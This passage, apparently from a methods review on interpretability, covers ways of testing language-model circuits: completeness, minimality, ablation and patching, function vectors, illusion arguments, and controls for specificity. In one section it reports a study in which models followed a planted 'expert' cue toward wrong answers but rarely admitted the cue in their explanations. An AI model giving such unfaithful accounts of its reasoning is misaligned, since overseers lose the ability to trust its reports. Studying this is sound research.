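Suppose we claim that H1 alone is the circuit in the invented example, and use accuracy for F. Removing H1 leaves the circuit at 50 percent and the full model at 95 percent. The difference is 45 points, so the circuit is incomplete.

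A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. For each component v, there must be some set K of other components in the circuit for which this difference is large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

If the circuit contains both H1 and H2, removing H1 alone changes nothing. But once H2 has been removed, removing H1 as well lowers accuracy from 95 to 50 percent. H1 therefore belongs in the circuit, although a test that ablates one component at a time would have excluded it.

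Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which gives more than 67 million possible choices of K, so they could test only a small sample. The circuit behaved much like the model when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the model's normal gap between the names. The circuit did better on minimality, but the standard was low, since a component passed if it changed the gap by at least 1 percent of its normal size.

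Another way to look for missing parts is to remove a circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that represent whether something is alive, and found almost nothing the second time in any of four models. According to the paper, the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. The search method is also a variant of EAP, which missed both heads of the OR gate in Chen and colleagues' toy model, so it might also miss a backup with two interchangeable parts.

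"Minimal" can also mean several things, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain. They distinguish four kinds of working circuit:

- **Quasi-minimal:** there is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component breaks it.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components breaks it.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no smaller circuit works.

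One example is a network that receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and should output x₂. A circuit for this task has three components, where v₁ outputs x₂ and both v₂ and v₃ output x₁. The circuit combines their outputs with XOR, so v₂ and v₃ always cancel and the result is x₂. Removing v₁ breaks the circuit, and so does removing only v₂ or only v₃, because the other is no longer cancelled. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which outputs x₂ by itself. The three-component circuit is therefore locally minimal but three times as large as it needs to be. Adding a fourth component that always outputs 0 would make the circuit only quasi-minimal, because that component could be removed without changing the result.

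Removing one head at a time makes an irrelevant pair look necessary here, whereas it made H1 and H2, a necessary pair, look irrelevant. Something similar could happen in language models, which also contain components that oppose each other. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the name that the name movers raise.

Stronger kinds of minimality take more tests to establish. In a model with 5,120 heads, like Llama-3.1 70B, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of 13 tests, and finding a locally minimal one takes up to about 26 million. Checking every subset to establish subset-minimality is infeasible. But if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. The XOR example doesn't meet this condition, because adding v₂ to v₁ breaks the circuit.

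Each test also has to establish that the circuit works, and researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use software that can prove statements about neural networks. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, then prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ for every input z in a continuous region:

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

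They can also prove that the circuit keeps working for every value that the components outside it could have when the input is in the region. This would make the choice between zero and mean ablation much less important. So far they have done this for standard image-recognition networks but not for language models.

### What a necessity test should report

The damage from an ablation is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* removed the 1 percent of units that responded most to a grammatical rule, and performance fell by 7.88 percent on average. Removing random units lowered it by 5.82 percent, so about three quarters of the drop could have come from removing any units.

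A control should remove the same number of components, preferably from the same layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, which destroyed 97.1 percent of the model's gain from seeing a text repeated. Removing 443 of the other heads destroyed only 2.9 percent. But the group included more than half the heads in 17 layers, so no set of other heads could match it layer by layer. The closest match shared 222 heads with the group and destroyed 90.5 percent of the gain. The group may therefore matter because of what its heads do or because of the layers they are in.

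A test should also report the damage at every number of removed heads, as Yang and colleagues did for ABA and ABB, because results for a single number can mislead. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed 3.6 percent of the gain in GPT-2 large and as much as 63.7 percent in another model. Five heads are a much smaller share of the heads in a large model, and they may contribute different amounts. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models after removing the same contribution from each, instead of the same number of heads.

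Researchers should remove components together as well as separately. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal produces a particular type of impaired language. In 50 sets of two or more heads, no head had the full effect when removed alone. Almost every head in a set was needed, but the paper notes that the search largely guaranteed this by discarding heads that weren't. Researchers who claim that a component is necessary should say whether their search guaranteed the result.

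The prompts used to choose components should be separate from those used to test them, because some components will score well on the first set by luck. Gupta and colleagues chose heads using 1,000 prompts and measured the main effects on 2,000 new ones. This guards against lucky choices, but not against choosing heads that matter only for the 30 sentence templates used to make both sets.

A component may contribute a lot to the model's answer even if ablating it has no visible effect. Another component may do the same work, later components may compensate, or the replacement activation may still contain the relation. Accuracy can also miss an effect, because an answer still counts as correct when its lead over the alternatives becomes much smaller. Reporting logits as well as accuracy would reveal the smaller lead, and preventing later components from responding to the ablation would reveal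 compensation. Without such checks, a null result shows only that the model can still answer the tested prompts correctly with that replacement.

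## How is it shown that a component is sufficient?

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying it produces the behaviour. No part of a language model literally meets this condition. An attention head, for example, only adds a vector to the residual stream, and the model needs its later layers to turn that vector into a word. Researchers who claim sufficiency therefore have to say what else was in place. Producing ABA answers is a much easier test for a set of heads when the rest of Llama is intact and the prompt contains two examples than when every other head is ablated.

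Whether a component looks sufficient can depend on what else is left running. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the activations of chosen tokens to zero, one layer at a time. In layer 4, GPT-2 did well when the question mark was the only token left intact, which makes the question mark look sufficient. But GPT-2 did badly when they zeroed only the full stops, even though this left the question mark intact. When they kept the full stops at zero and left more of the other tokens intact, accuracy fell. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that these tokens "dilute" the information at the question mark.

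Researchers mainly use three tests of sufficiency. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the researcher supplies | What else the model has | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one activation | Its value from a normal run, during a run on an altered prompt | The whole model and everything the alteration left in place | The activation carries enough of what the alteration removed |
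| Add a vector to a prompt without examples | A vector that stands for the relation | The whole model, but no examples | The model can apply the relation once the vector has selected it |
| Run a circuit alone | The circuit's components | Whatever the researcher didn't ablate, often including every MLP layer | The circuit can do the task without the ablated components |

### The two directions of patching

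Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information the behaviour depends on. Denoising copies a component's clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies its corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component's normal output is necessary for the behaviour.

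Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used denoising to follow a relation through kinship chains. In one two-step story, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should answer "daughter" immediately. For the patching, they wrote stories that contained only brothers and sisters, then changed one relation so that the answer became "uncle" or "aunt". They ran the model on the altered story, restored the original residual stream at one layer and position, and calculated:

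recovery = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

D is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of its new answer. If D is 3 for the original story, −2 for the altered story and 2 after the patch, the patch restores 4 of the 5 points lost, so recovery is 0.8. Negative recovery scores count as zero.

Restoring the altered word before the first layer always gives a perfect score, because it undoes the alteration. Restoring the final position after the last layer does too, because it copies the answer. Patches at the layers in between are more informative. High recovery at the altered word means that the information needed for the answer has not yet been copied to other positions, and high recovery at the final position means that it has arrived there. Where both scores are low, the information is passing through other positions, and neither activation is sufficient.

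In most of the pretrained models, recovery at the altered word dropped at earlier layers when the story was longer, so information about the relation left that word sooner. It also reached the final position sooner, but not in stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. These models passed information from earlier relations to later kinship words before reaching the question, and used more layers to do so in longer stories.

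Each setting used at most 30 stories. The researchers kept a story if the alteration changed the model's top prediction, whether or not either prediction was correct. The results therefore describe how relations influence predictions, many of which were wrong in the pretrained models.

In the trained models, restoring "brother" in a story that had been altered to "uncle" also worked much less well than the opposite patch, restoring "uncle" in a story that contained "brother". Curth and colleagues found that the models attend less to sibling relations, probably because adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. By the time of the patch, "uncle" has therefore affected later words much more than "brother" would have, and restoring one activation can't undo that influence. Whether an activation is sufficient can thus depend on how the corrupted prompt has already affected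 other parts of the model.

### Indirect effects and interactions

The part of a prompt's effect that passes through a particular component is called an indirect effect. Let Y be a measure of the behaviour, a the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. M(a) is the component's activation on the clean prompt. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching measure different quantities:

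natural indirect effect (noising) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure indirect effect (denoising) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The terminology varies. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it as the quantity that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. The difference between the two is the interaction, which measures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

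natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

An invented example with two heads shows how large the difference can be. The first four columns of numbers give the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and the last three describe H1.

| How the heads combine | Both clean | Only H1 clean | Only H2 clean | Neither clean | Pure effect of H1 | Natural effect of H1 | Interaction |
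|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Contributions add | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

As with Chen and colleagues' gates, noising misses H1 in the first row and denoising misses it in the second.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found both problems in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. Their corrupted prompts contained three different names. Restoring one name mover head in a corrupted run raised the gap between the two names by 2.575 logits, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered the gap by only 0.294 logits. The interaction is −2.281, so nearly all of the head's effect disappears when the rest of the model works normally.

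By contrast, restoring a head that detects the repeated name does almost nothing in a run without a repetition, because the heads it works with have no repetition to respond to. When the researchers ranked all 144 heads by natural effect, the nine heads that detect the repetition or help to do so were all in the top 26. Only one of the nine was in the top 26 by pure effect. Four backup heads moved the other way, ranking between 15th and 128th by natural effect but between 4th and 12th by pure effect.

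For three of these four backups, ablating the name movers changed their effect by at most 0.02 logits, so overlap with the name movers does not seem to explain why those three have small natural effects. A negative interaction shows that something else in the model makes a head less important, but not which component is responsible.

Interactions tend to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. For prompts that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlated at 0.996. For the prompts with names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was as low as 0.15. But similar prompts can make relevant components look unimportant. A corrupted prompt that only swaps the names still contains a repetition. With those prompts, none of GPT-2 small's four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by natural effect, although one had ranked second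 with the three-name prompts.

### Function vectors

A corrupted prompt usually still contains a good deal of the task, such as its format. It is harder to make a model apply a relation when the prompt contains no examples at all. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this by adding a single vector. To extract the vector for "opposite of", they proceeded as follows:

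1. Run the model on prompts with several solved examples ("old : new") and a word to complete. Average each attention head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples so that the pairs no longer share a relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
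4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448.
5. Add together the averages of these heads for "opposite of". The sum is the function vector v.

Step 3 is a denoising test. The vector v was added to the residual stream h at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

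| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Shuffled examples still show what kind of word the answer should be, such as a French one, which helps explain why the models do better on them even without the vector.

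The function vector is an average over prompts with many different answers, so it can't contain the opposite of a particular new word. The later layers have to produce that opposite. Consistent with this, the vector had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers. The vector is sufficient to select a relation in a model that can already apply it.

Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, adjusted the numbers in a function vector to make the right answers more probable on a small set of word pairs, without changing the model. They then tested the adjusted vector on new pairs, again without examples in the prompt.

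| Model and relations | No vector | Original vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 15 simple relations | 5.1% | 54.1% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 simple relations | 2.8% | 65.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-J, 79 more abstract relations | 8.8% | 30.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 79 more abstract relations | 11.1% | 32.7% | 60.8% |

For the abstract relations, such as cause and effect, the model was scored as correct if the right answer was among its top five. Each of these relations had only ten pairs for fine-tuning and three to five for testing, but the gains were large and consistent.

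It is less clear what we can learn from the gains about the model's own mechanism. The original vector is made of outputs that the heads produce when the model sees examples, but fine-tuning can move it to any value that produces the right answers, including values the model never reaches by itself. Kang and colleagues got worse results when they fine-tuned vectors that started from random numbers, so the original vector is a useful starting point. But in larger models, random vectors could produce nearly as good results with more training. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites an experiment that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour. At most a few of them could resemble the vector that the model normally uses.

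Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied the method to two models that take images and text. Each picture contained several objects, and the model had to name the one in a given relation to another, such as "above". In one test, none of the objects had appeared in training:

| Model | Four examples in the prompt | Original vector, no examples | Fine-tuned vector, no examples |
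|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

The 72.2 percent shows that Qwen's later layers can find the right object if they receive a suitable vector. But Qwen got only 21.3 percent right when given examples, which suggests that it doesn't produce such a vector from them. The fine-tuned vector is therefore sufficient for the behaviour without being part of the mechanism that normally produces it.

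Both groups also combined vectors to handle relations for which they had trained none. Given the pair "blindness : sight", Kang and colleagues measured how strongly each of 118 relation vectors made the model produce "sight" after "blindness". They used these results to set the weights w in a composite vector,

v_composite = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₁₈v₁₁₈

and added it to help the model complete "poverty : ?". On 40 analogies between distant topics, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 61.0 percent, counting the top five answers. But a composite of the original function vectors reached only 50 percent, which is three more problems than GPT-J solved without help. The rest of the improvement came from fine-tuning the vectors and from training a formula for the weights on other analogies. On analogies between similar topics, the full method made little difference to GPT-J and slightly lowered Llama-2's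 accuracy.

Fu and colleagues combined vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to handle diagonal relations such as "above left", using weights set directly from the model's probabilities. Qwen's accuracy was 45.1 percent with the composite vector and 28.7 percent with four ordinary examples.

A vector extracted from prompts with examples may also fail when the model performs the same task without examples. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adapted to track eight states. Vectors from example prompts transferred poorly to the sequences on which the model normally tracks these states, so the researchers extracted new vectors from those sequences.

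### Running a circuit alone

The strongest of the three tests keeps a circuit and ablates everything else. Wang and colleagues scored faithfulness, the closeness of the match to the full model, as a difference:

F(M) − F(C)

As before, F is the average logit gap, M the full model and C the circuit alone. A score of zero is perfect. Some researchers report a share instead, where ∅ is the model with both the circuit and everything else ablated:

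(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Both scores compare averages, so a circuit can look faithful even if it is too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others. Faithfulness also differs from accuracy. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, so a circuit that gets more answers right than the model is not faithful.

When Vaidvanathan and colleagues kept the 26 heads of the circuit for names and gave every other head its output from a corrupted prompt, the gap fell by 1.44 logits. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, so the circuit accounts for about 61 percent of what the heads contribute. But corrupting only the circuit lowered the gap by 4.75 logits, more than corrupting every head did. A single number therefore can't describe the contribution of the 118 omitted heads, because they favour the correct name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it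 is corrupted.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested whether a circuit for a form of relational inference was sufficient and necessary. They gave GPT-2 Medium syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the logits of C and B. To find the circuit, they patched clean activations into two kinds of corrupted prompt. In one, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the chain between A and C. In the other, they replaced all the letters to find the heads that carry particular letters to the final position.

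From these experiments and the heads' attention patterns, they proposed the following mechanism:

1. Some heads favour B, because "all A are" was followed by B earlier in the prompt.
2. Induction heads at the second B pick up information from the first B.
3. A head in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a signal against B at the position of C.
4. Later heads carry information to the final position, where C overtakes B.

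To test necessity, Kim and colleagues replaced the output of each head in the circuit with its average, and the preference for C fell. To test sufficiency, they did the same to all the other heads, and the circuit restored the full model's performance. The MLP layers kept running, so the heads are sufficient only in combination with those layers.

Kim and colleagues then ran the same circuit on syllogisms made of words. It was still necessary in every case, and it was largely sufficient when the premises were true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal"), but not when they were false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). They suggest that other heads carry knowledge about the world that interferes with the circuit. But removing heads that only interfere should improve performance. Since the circuit did worse without the other heads, some of them probably help the model with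 false premises.

Another experiment gives better evidence that knowledge plays a part. Changing A should not affect the choice between B and C. With letters, the change made almost no difference on average, but with words it lowered C's lead by 0.66 logits, though the effect varied a lot between prompts.

Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever their terms refer to. It was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which GPT-2 preferred the right answer at least 60 percent of the time. On three forms with accuracies of 53 to 59 percent, it was necessary but not sufficient. It also passed both tests on a form where accuracy was only 43 percent, so it reproduced GPT-2's behavior even where GPT-2 usually preferred the wrong answer. Accuracy on the original form was only 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for a random choice between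 the two terms.

Repeating the patching in other models produced similar patterns in Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Pythia models. In Qwen2.5, the suppression happened at the final position instead. The smallest Pythia models showed no stable pattern.

The circuit may not be combining the two premises. In these prompts, A and B each appear twice and C appears once, so a model could answer correctly by suppressing repeated letters. The proposed mechanism works in a similar way, and resembles the circuit that outputs "Mary" because "John" appears twice. Kim and colleagues describe it as a form of error correction, unlike the way an expert would apply a rule of logic. The tests support the claim that these heads are sufficient for favoring C, but they don't establish that favoring C requires the relation "all … are".

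### When a patch opens a new pathway

Sometimes researchers patch only one direction within an activation, because a whole activation may contain much more than the relation. To copy the part of activation h_A that lies along a direction v of length 1 into h_B, they calculate:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, such as (2, 0) for ABA and (−2, 0) for ABB. Later layers don't use the first number. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on every prompt, so the component has no influence on which rule the model follows.

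Patching from ABA into ABB along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 adds (2, 2) to (−2, 0), which gives (0, 2). The patch has turned a difference that the model does not use into a change in the second number, which normally stays at 0. As a result, the answer may change to fit ABA.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2, on the task with names, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. The direction appeared to encode the order of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. As a check, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. They regard the original result as an illusion if the remaining part has much less effect.

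Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good explanations. Their example, adapted from Makelov and colleagues, is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3, where H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x

H3 carries the signal. If the input is 1 and we patch in the value of H3 from a run with input 5, the output changes from 1 to 5. But part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output, because the output weights let a change in H2 cancel a change in H3. If we remove that part, the same patch changes the output only to 1.8. The check would therefore classify H3 as an illusion.

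Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the directions in the MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2 percent of the time, whereas GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of the original sentences right. They conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how much the patch reduced the gap between the names' logits, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer.

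The reply shows that the check can give false alarms, but the original worry remains, because the algebra is correct and a search that rewards only a change in the output does not penalize directions like the diagonal one. Checking whether the patched activation looks normal is also not enough. The value (0, 2) never occurs naturally, but patching H3 also produces an activation that never occurs naturally, because H1 and H3 are always equal in an ordinary run.

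Better evidence comes from the components that write to a direction and those that read from it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that does seem to encode the order of the names, and they supported this with experiments on how the model uses the direction as well as on the final answer. For a direction said to carry role A, researchers could test whether the symbol abstraction heads write to it on an ordinary prompt, and whether the retrieval heads respond when it changes.

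## How is it shown that the effect is specific to the relation?

Removing a set of heads can ruin a model's ABA answers, and restoring their outputs can bring the answers back, even if the heads do nothing specific to ABA. They may help the model process any text, or they may carry a token that happens to be the answer. Researchers who claim that an effect is specific to the relation have to rule out both explanations.

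### Other explanations and their controls

Suppose we patch one head in the earlier prompt "The Godfather is to Francis Ford Coppola as Jaws is to", whose answer is Steven Spielberg. We replace the head's output with its output from a donor prompt, "Psycho is to Bernard Herrmann as Titanic is to". Herrmann composed the music for *Psycho*, so the donor's relation is "composer of" and its answer is James Horner. If the head carries the relation, the patch should move the model towards John Williams, the composer for *Jaws*. The table gives a control for each other thing the head might be doing.

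| Other explanation | Control | Expected result if the head carries the relation |
|---|---|---|
| The head matters for all text | Remove it, remove similar heads from the same layer, and test unrelated tasks | Removing it harms analogies more than removing the other heads does, and mostly spares unrelated tasks |
| Any foreign activation would move the output | Use a neutral donor of the same length that contains no such relation | Little movement towards John Williams |
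| The head carries the donor's items | Use a donor with the original relation but other items: "Psycho is to Alfred Hitchcock as Titanic is to" | The answer stays Steven Spielberg |
| The head carries the donor's answer | Check which composer the model names after the original patch | John Williams, not James Horner |
| The head carries the prompt format | Use a donor that asks in a plain question who composed the music for *Titanic* | The same movement towards John Williams |

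Yang and colleagues' abstract condition, in which two prompts share an answer but give it different roles, is a control for the answer.

### Matched heads and unrelated tasks

An ablation also has to remove the intended component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a mistake in existing code. A transformer computes each head's output separately, then mixes them all with one matrix. The code set part of the result to zero after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with the effects of removing single heads correctly (correlation 0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

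Huang then used the correct method on a copying task, in which the model sees four words and then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. The five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts also had large effects on 100 new ones. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets or 1,000 layer-matched sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

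This result doesn't establish that the heads are specific to copying, though it is strong by the standards of most ablation studies. Huang measured the same heads' effect on simple sums and subtracted it from their effect on copying. The difference was only 0.139, so removing the heads must have harmed performance on the sums by about 0.27. About 8 percent of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27 percent of random sets had a difference at least that large. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, did pass this test.

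Sums have another problem as a control task, because GPT-2 small got none of them right even before the ablation. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have found that removing the heads had no effect on arithmetic, and might have concluded that the heads were specific to copying. Huang used log-probabilities because an unrelated task is only informative if the model's measured performance can get worse.

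### Neutral donors and scrambled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) provides a general standard for such controls, although it studies how models explain their own answers rather than analogy. It used multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their choice. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue anyway.

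The standard is to compare an intervention's effect with that of a matched null:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

I_C is the intervention meant to act through a variable C, in this case the option the expert names. The null intervention, I₀, is applied at the same place and built in the same way, but contains no information about C. Δ measures how far the output moves in the predicted direction, where 1 is how far it would move if the option named in the prompt were changed.

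One experiment with Qwen3-1.7B patched activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained its answer. The patch moved the output by 0.194, but this was weak evidence that information about the cue had affected the explanation, because the output moved by 0.189 when the donor's cue named a different option. Most of the effect came from misaligned positions, since the patch had put activations for words in the cue onto unrelated words. Eftekharizadeh corrected this by using a neutral sentence of the same length, and the difference between the two donors was then indistinguishable from zero. A sham donor, whose expert recommended an option that did not exist, had an effect ten times as large as the real donor's.

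In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations by recording, for each question, how the activation changed when the cue named a different option. These changes gave an estimated vector for each option, and subtracting one option's vector from another's gave a direction for that pair. In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions accounted for about 95 percent of the changes on new questions. Removing the relevant direction moved the explanation by 0.0028, or 0.28 percent of the effect of actually changing the cue. This effect was tiny but reliably larger than that of removing a random direction with the same statistical shape as the activations.

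Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option each cue named, and fitted the directions again. Removing these new directions still reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The original result therefore failed the study's criterion, which required this control to produce clearly less than half of the effect. The result would have looked specific if the random direction had been the only control.

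Scrambling isn't a perfect control. The scrambled data contained three to four times as many different pairs of options as the real data, so the fits differed in more than whether the labels were true. Two directions of equal length can also change an activation by different amounts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the changes were of similar size. In Llama-3.2-1B, where one result did pass, the real direction changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled one, which could explain its larger effect.

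The same control could be built for a relation, although this is an application of the method and not something that Eftekharizadeh tested:

1. Choose several relations that apply to the same words, such as "opposite of", "synonym of" and "French translation of". For each word, write prompts whose examples show each relation.
2. Record the activation h at the last position under two of the relations, R and R′, and calculate the difference d = h(R′) − h(R). Most of what comes from the word itself cancels out.
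3. Use the differences for many words to estimate one vector per relation. The direction from R to R′ is the difference between their vectors.
4. Randomly reassign the names of the relations, separately for each word, and fit the directions again from the same activations.
5. On new words, replace the part of the activation along each direction with its value from the R′ prompt. Measure how far the output moves towards the answer that R′ would give.
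6. Subtract the effect of the scrambled direction from that of the real one, and report how much each intervention changed the activation.

Suppose that for the word "hot", the real direction moves the output 0.40 of the way from "cold" to "chaud", and the scrambled direction moves it 0.28 of the way. The specificity is the difference, 0.12. The remaining 0.28, or 70 percent of the effect, doesn't depend on which relation the examples showed.

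This control would not separate the relation from the answer, because changing the relation usually changes the answer too. Eftekharizadeh's experiment had a similar limitation, since a cue naming a different option also disagreed with the answer the model was explaining. For relations, the solution is to add prompts in which two relations lead to the same answer, as Yang and colleagues did with "idle".

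### Double dissociation

If an ablation ruins analogies but leaves an unrelated task intact, the analogies may just be more fragile, since any damage to a model is likely to impair its hardest tasks first. A double dissociation guards against this by adding a second intervention that harms the unrelated task and spares the analogies. If both results hold, neither task can be the more fragile one in general.

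*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy meanings.

| Heads removed | Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Copying nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction heads | Accuracy drops | No effect |
| Token induction heads | The model can still do these tasks | The model fails |

The errors fit this division. When a model with a few of its token induction heads removed was asked to copy a sentence word for word, it paraphrased the sentence. When asked to copy code, it produced code with the same meaning in a different form.

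This result separates meaning from exact wording, but it doesn't separate one relation from another, because the model uses the same concept heads for translation, synonyms and antonyms. For the ABA rule, a double dissociation between relation and items would require two interventions. One would make the model choose the wrong item from "ks ixe" while leaving it able to repeat both items when asked. The other would make it garble the items but still choose the one in the first position.

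### Two options that pull apart

In relational match-to-sample, the relation and the items favour different answers, so a model's choice shows which of the two it relies on more. *Matching Object or Relation?*, by Minegishi and colleagues, used this task to look for separate mechanisms in models that take images and text.

Each trial shows two sample images that share a pattern, such as small-large-small, and gives both the same nonsense name. The model must say which of two further images, A or B, also has that name. One of these, the relational match, has the same pattern but a new shape and, where possible, new colours and sizes. The other, the object match, contains only objects that appeared in the samples but breaks the pattern. Minegishi and colleagues presented every trial with the images in both orders.

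When models had to answer directly, how often they chose the relational match varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32 percent of the time and mostly chose the object match instead, while GPT-5.4 always chose the relational match. In the Gemma-4 family, the rate rose from 26 percent in the smallest model to 100 percent in the largest.

The two options differ in other ways that a model might exploit. The objects within each sample all have the same shape, as do those in the relational match, but the object match mixes shapes. Minegishi and colleagues therefore made a version in which both options had uniform shapes, and the rates of six models changed by less than two percentage points. The relational match is also the only option with a new shape, so a model could choose it for its novelty. Gemma-4-26B probably doesn't, because its choices changed when the samples had only the number of objects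 in common. The relational match was still the option with new objects, but the model chose it only 57 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent on the main task.

The researchers compared the models' activations at the end of each image to see whether, at each layer, the samples were more similar to the relational match or to the object match. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the object match was closer in the early layers and the relational match was closer in later ones. The change came about 45 percent of the way through the 4B model and 30 percent of the way through the 9B model. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the object match was closer at every layer.

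These similarities don't establish what determines the answer. The smallest model's activations strongly favoured the object match, but the model chose it only half the time. A high value on one of the two scores also tends to lower the other, because the patterns of similarity that define them correlate at −0.5.

For causal evidence, Minegishi and colleagues patched single heads in Gemma-4-26B at the position where the model gives its answer. The patches came from a donor prompt in which the relational match was image B instead of image A. Patching most heads had almost no effect. Patching the strongest relational head, in layer 28 of 30, reduced the preference for the relational answer by about one logit. Patching a head in layer 12, which the researchers call an object head, had the opposite effect. In six other models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

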